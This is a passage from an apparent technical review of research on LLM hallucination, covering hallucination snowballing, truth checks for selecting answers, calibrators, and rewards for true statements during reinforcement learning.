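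In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, an AI judge labelled 253 wrong answers by leading models on Spanish health exams. It attributed 39.1% to gaps in knowledge, 26.9% to reasoning errors and only 1.6% to hallucination. The last figure understates how often the models stated something false, because each answer got only one main label, and a model that lacks the knowledge but answers anyway will usually state something false. No clinician checked the labels, and two AI judges agreed on them only moderately (a kappa of 0.43).

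The answer key can be wrong too. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had two sources of official answers for the residency exam, and the two disagreed on 43 of 773 questions, 30 of them from the 2017 exam. When all four models gave the same answer to a 2017 question, that answer matched the key only 36% of the time, compared with 85% to 93% in other years. The researchers dropped 2017 from their main analysis.

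Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the key is wrong for 5% of them. The model will be marked wrong on about 14.5% of the questions, but almost a third of those answers will be right. A study of wrong answers that follow true statements would include many of these correct answers.

### False statements that defend an answer

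Sometimes the wrong answer comes first and produces the false statement. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college. Both models nearly always answered yes or no in their first token. ChatGPT answered 39.87% correctly and GPT-4 16.6%.

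Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. Asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it answered no. When given their own false claims separately, ChatGPT classified 67.37% of them as false and GPT-4 classified 87.03% as false. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing. Once the model has written "no", the most consistent continuation is a reason for "no", and if no true reason exists, the model writes a false one.

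Snowballing differs from the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, where a model doesn't know a fact, such as someone's birthday, and will get it wrong in any setting. A snowballed falsehood contradicts something the model can get right, so asking for the fact on its own helps to tell the two apart. The test also needs true claims. Zhang and colleagues' rates cover only false claims, so a model that tended to say no would have done well.

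They also chose questions that these models couldn't work out in a single step, which makes snowballing look more common than it is in ordinary use. Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and left at most 10% on the primes and 30% on a third set, about connecting flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim. In one answer, ChatGPT invented a flight at one step and used it in the route at the next.

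The same thing happens inside reasoning traces. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes steps that misstate a fact in context, although the model gets it right without that context, and calls this very common. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that late steps tend to draw on earlier faulty ones, and that models sometimes wrongly revise correct steps.

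It is less clear whether reflection makes errors worse. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found about 2.12 times as much reflection in hallucinated traces as in a control group, and concluded that reflection amplifies errors. But hard questions probably cause both more reflection and more errors. Lee and colleagues found that explicit corrections usually improved a step, which suggests that reflection can help.

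Repairing the first error is a better test. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) proposes cutting off a response at its first mistake, inserting either the correct fact or a different wrong one, and letting the model continue. If later errors disappear only when the correct fact is inserted, the first mistake was causing them.

Snowballing should affect reasoning traces more than the statements from Liu and colleagues' generator. The generator writes each of its 20 statements from the same prompt, before any answer exists, so no statement is influenced by an earlier one. A reasoning trace is one continuous text. If it names a candidate answer early, the model recalls every later fact with that answer in its context and may favor facts that support it.

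## Using truth checks to improve answers

Truth checks can be useful even if the truth of a model's statements has little effect on its answers. A false statement written to defend a wrong answer didn't cause the mistake, but finding it is still a good reason to distrust the answer. Truth checks can help a system choose among several attempts at the same question only if the attempts with true statements are more often right. When a system decides which questions to leave unanswered, it can also use the fact that hard questions tend to produce both false statements and wrong answers, because it should decline those questions.

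### Choosing among attempts

Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that discards unsuitable traces. They sorted Gemini 2.5 Flash's 100 traces for each question into three overlapping groups and calculated the chance that a random trace from each group led to a correct answer. They dropped questions where any group was empty, leaving 975 of 1,000 on SimpleQA Verified and 961 on EntityQuestions.

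| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose recalled facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Keeping traces that recalled any facts, true or false, produced 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained on SimpleQA Verified (about two-thirds) and 1.5 of the 2.9 points gained on EntityQuestions (about half). The remaining points on both benchmarks came from checking whether the recalled facts were true.

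Requiring true facts takes much more compute than requiring facts of any kind, since for the latter the system only has to find out whether a trace contains one. For a trace with ten facts, the researchers' procedure takes five model calls to extract and filter the facts, then ten more to check them with web search, one per fact. The pooled results suggest that only about a quarter of the traces with facts on SimpleQA Verified had no false ones, so a system would need about four traces, and roughly 40 searches, to find one. It could save some searches by abandoning a trace at the first false fact, but hard questions would need many more attempts.

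A system with web search could look up the tenth king of Nepal directly. Checking the background facts makes more sense when those facts are written down somewhere but the answer isn't. It also makes more sense during training, when developers pay for the checks only once, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest this in a June 2026 blog post.

The simulation compares selection only with a single random attempt. A fairer comparison would be with the most common answer across many attempts, which a system could return without checking any facts.

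Selection worked much better on Ye and Durrett's synthetic puzzles, where a program can check the explanations. InstructGPT proposed up to five answers to each puzzle, each followed by an explanation, and the program chose the first answer whose explanation matched sentences in the puzzle text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. But in these puzzles, a true explanation that fits its answer proves the answer right, so the program was nearly checking the answers themselves.

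### Choosing among statements

Chen and colleagues selected background texts instead of whole attempts. ChatGPT wrote five texts per question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest weighted sum of CONNER's scores for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. Average helpfulness rose by 43%, from 0.146 to 0.209, but validity, which measures whether the answer was right, rose only from 43.45% to 44.28%. That would be about four more right answers on 500 questions, the size of the study's main tests.

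Helpfulness here is an automatic measure, not a person's judgment. It compares the probability of the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ after the generated text $k$ with its probability after randomly chosen texts $k^-$:

$$S_{\text{help}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\log P(a \mid q, k)}{\text{average of } \log P(a \mid q, k^-)}\right)$$

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 2% after an irrelevant text. Raising helpfulness from 0.146 to 0.209 then means raising the correct answer's probability after the generated knowledge from 3.5% to 4.5%. If the model gives some wrong answer a probability of 60%, it will still choose that wrong answer. Validity depends only on the answer the model gives, so validity doesn't change.

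The two measures also ranked the two models differently in the study's main results. When the prompts included demonstrations, LLaMA's texts scored higher than ChatGPT's on helpfulness (0.253 against 0.197) but led to lower validity (40.49% against 42.36%).

The experiment also does not show what selecting for truth alone would achieve, because its score combines truth with informativeness. Text gets a higher informativeness score when GPT-2 assigns it a lower probability. In Chen and colleagues' example, "Chicago" would count as more informative than "Washington" for a question about the capital of the United States. Depending on the weights, the combined score could rank a false statement above a true but more predictable one.

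### Withholding doubtful answers

Truth checks look more valuable for deciding when not to answer. Gekhman and colleagues' pooled results for EntityQuestions suggest that a system that answered only after a clean trace would be right about 71% of the time, compared with about 58% if it answered after every trace with facts. It would answer about two-thirds of the questions. On SimpleQA Verified, it would be right 41% of the time instead of 30%, but would answer only about a quarter of the questions. The researchers didn't test such a system, and these estimates exclude traces with facts that the checker couldn't settle.

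This rule would also throw away many right answers, since 32.2% of hallucinated traces on EntityQuestions led to one. A calibrator is less drastic. It adjusts the model's confidence in an answer using other information, such as a rough measure of whether the explanation is true. Ye and Durrett built calibrators for InstructGPT using word overlap. For each sentence $E$ of an explanation, they found the paragraph $P$ of the supplied text that shared the most words with it and calculated

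$$V(E) = \max_{P} \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}$$

An explanation's score is that of its lowest-scoring sentence. Word overlap is a crude measure of support. In one example, the model wrote that the manga "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters, but the number in the text was 24. Three of the five whole words in "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters" appear in the relevant paragraph, and correcting the number would raise the count only to four. A true sentence in different words could easily score lower than a false one copied almost word for word.

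The calibrator combines this score $v$ with the model's original probabilities $p$:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. A small set of labelled examples determines the weights $W$ and the constants $b$, and the language model does not change.

On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, InstructGPT scored 59.4% when it explained its answers. With 128 labelled examples, a calibrator that used only the probabilities raised this to 65.4%, and one that also used word overlap raised it to 68.5%. With only 32 examples, adding word overlap gave no advantage. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that factuality doesn't really apply to explanations in this task, so the three-point gain from word overlap isn't evidence that checking truth helps.

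AdvHotpot is a better test because its explanations state facts that the text can support or contradict. To measure how well the model could choose which questions to answer, the researchers ranked its answers by confidence, calculated the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and took the area under the resulting curve. The area was 64.4 with the model's own confidence. The calibrator raised it to 66.0 when trained on 32 labelled examples and to 68.8 when trained on 64.

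InstructGPT's average accuracy on these questions was 58.2%, so a random ranking would score about 58 and a perfect one about 90. The calibrator achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random ranking, compared with a fifth for the model's own confidence. That's useful for a method that only counts words, but the method needs a supplied text. To check statements that a model recalls from memory, a system would first have to find evidence or use another model to judge them.

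### Rewarding true statements in training

Developers can also train a model to write better statements. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding true statements will improve answers only if the truth of the statements itself helps the model answer correctly, or if the training has some other useful effect.

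Any such reward should be compared with the simpler method of rewarding right answers. Ma and Hewitt used this simpler method to train GPT-OSS-20B on questions from TriviaQA. An exact answer earned one point, an output that contained the right answer among other words earned half a point, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On the much harder SimpleQA, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. Training the model to imitate its own traces that had led to right answers raised TriviaQA accuracy less, to 63.8%.

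The average trace grew from 94 to 107 tokens, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. When training corrected an answer, the model often just named the right answer earlier. They didn't check the facts in the traces, so the ten-point gain may not have required truer statements.

Ying and colleagues also rewarded their generator only for right answers. In a test without retrieved facts, this training raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 24.2% to 30.0%. The judge found that over 80% of the statements went beyond what the retrieved facts implied. The paper's abstract calls these statements factual knowledge, but the judge didn't check whether they were true.

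*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for true statements during training. GPT-4o-mini split each reasoning trace into facts and checked them against a knowledge base. The model earned up to one point, depending on the share of facts the knowledge base supported. It also earned two points for a right answer and one for declining to answer, and lost one for a wrong answer. It gained another point for following the required format and lost one for breaking it.

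The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 300 SimpleQA questions. The "answer" reward includes the point for declining.

| Rewards used in training | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and truth | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
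| All three, but declining loses a point | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

With all three rewards, wrong answers fell by 20 points because the model learned to decline more often. It got only five of the 300 questions right both before and after training. Declining more often still helps users, who are better off with no answer than a wrong one, but most of the improvement came from the reward for answers and refusals. Adding the truth reward to the other two removed only nine more wrong answers. TruthRL, a method that scores right answers, wrong answers and expressions of uncertainty differently, did almost as well in the same tests, with 61.0% wrong.

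The point for declining matters so much because of how guesses are scored. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$ points on average. Declining earns one point, so guessing scores higher on average only if $p$ is above two-thirds. If declining loses a point instead, a guess can never score worse than declining, and the model goes back to guessing.

The truth reward had a different effect on a Chinese version of SimpleQA. Adding it to the other two rewards raised the share of right answers from 4.0% to 6.7%, but wrong answers also rose, from 41.0% to 58.3%, because the model declined fewer questions. On GPQA, the hard science questions, the model scored 47.5% with the format and truth rewards and 39.4% with the format reward alone. With all three rewards it scored 36.9%, so it's unclear whether the truth reward helps with reasoning.

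The traces also became much shorter during training, while the share of true facts in them rose. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the limits of its knowledge. But their reward could also encourage a model to say less. A trace with only one fact, a true one, scores 1, while a trace with nine true facts and one false one scores 0.9. Adding a claim raises the score only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the trace, so the reward favors safe, general statements. If the model leaves out uncertain but relevant facts, it may also lose some of the benefit of factual priming. Shorter traces alone can't show which explanation is right.

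Truth checks can be added to training without shortening responses. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, scored each sentence of the reasoning as 1 if Wikipedia passages attached to the question supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. They added the average score to the reward for a right answer. They also adjusted the training for individual sentences, making contradicted sentences less likely even in attempts that scored well overall, and supported sentences more likely even in attempts that scored badly. Responses were about as long as with ordinary answer-based training, but their sentences were better supported.

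Training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on MATH-500 from 35.7% to 75.5%. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include the effect of ordinary training on mathematics. Li and Ng also trained a version on the same data with only the answer reward. It did worse on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA than the version also rewarded for supported sentences, which is better evidence that this reward helps. But in HaluEval-QA a model chooses the correct answer from two candidates, so the test doesn't measure whether the background statements a model writes are true.

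More factual training data didn't always improve results. Accuracy on MATH-500 was similar with 1,000 to 4,000 factual questions but lower with 8,000. The gains on HaluEval-QA stopped growing after 2,000.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* criticizes methods of this kind for depending largely on external knowledge to detect hallucinations. In Ren and colleagues' scheme, this dependence means that a true fact missing from the knowledge base gets no more reward than a false one, so training can make a model less likely to state obscure facts, even ones it recalls correctly.
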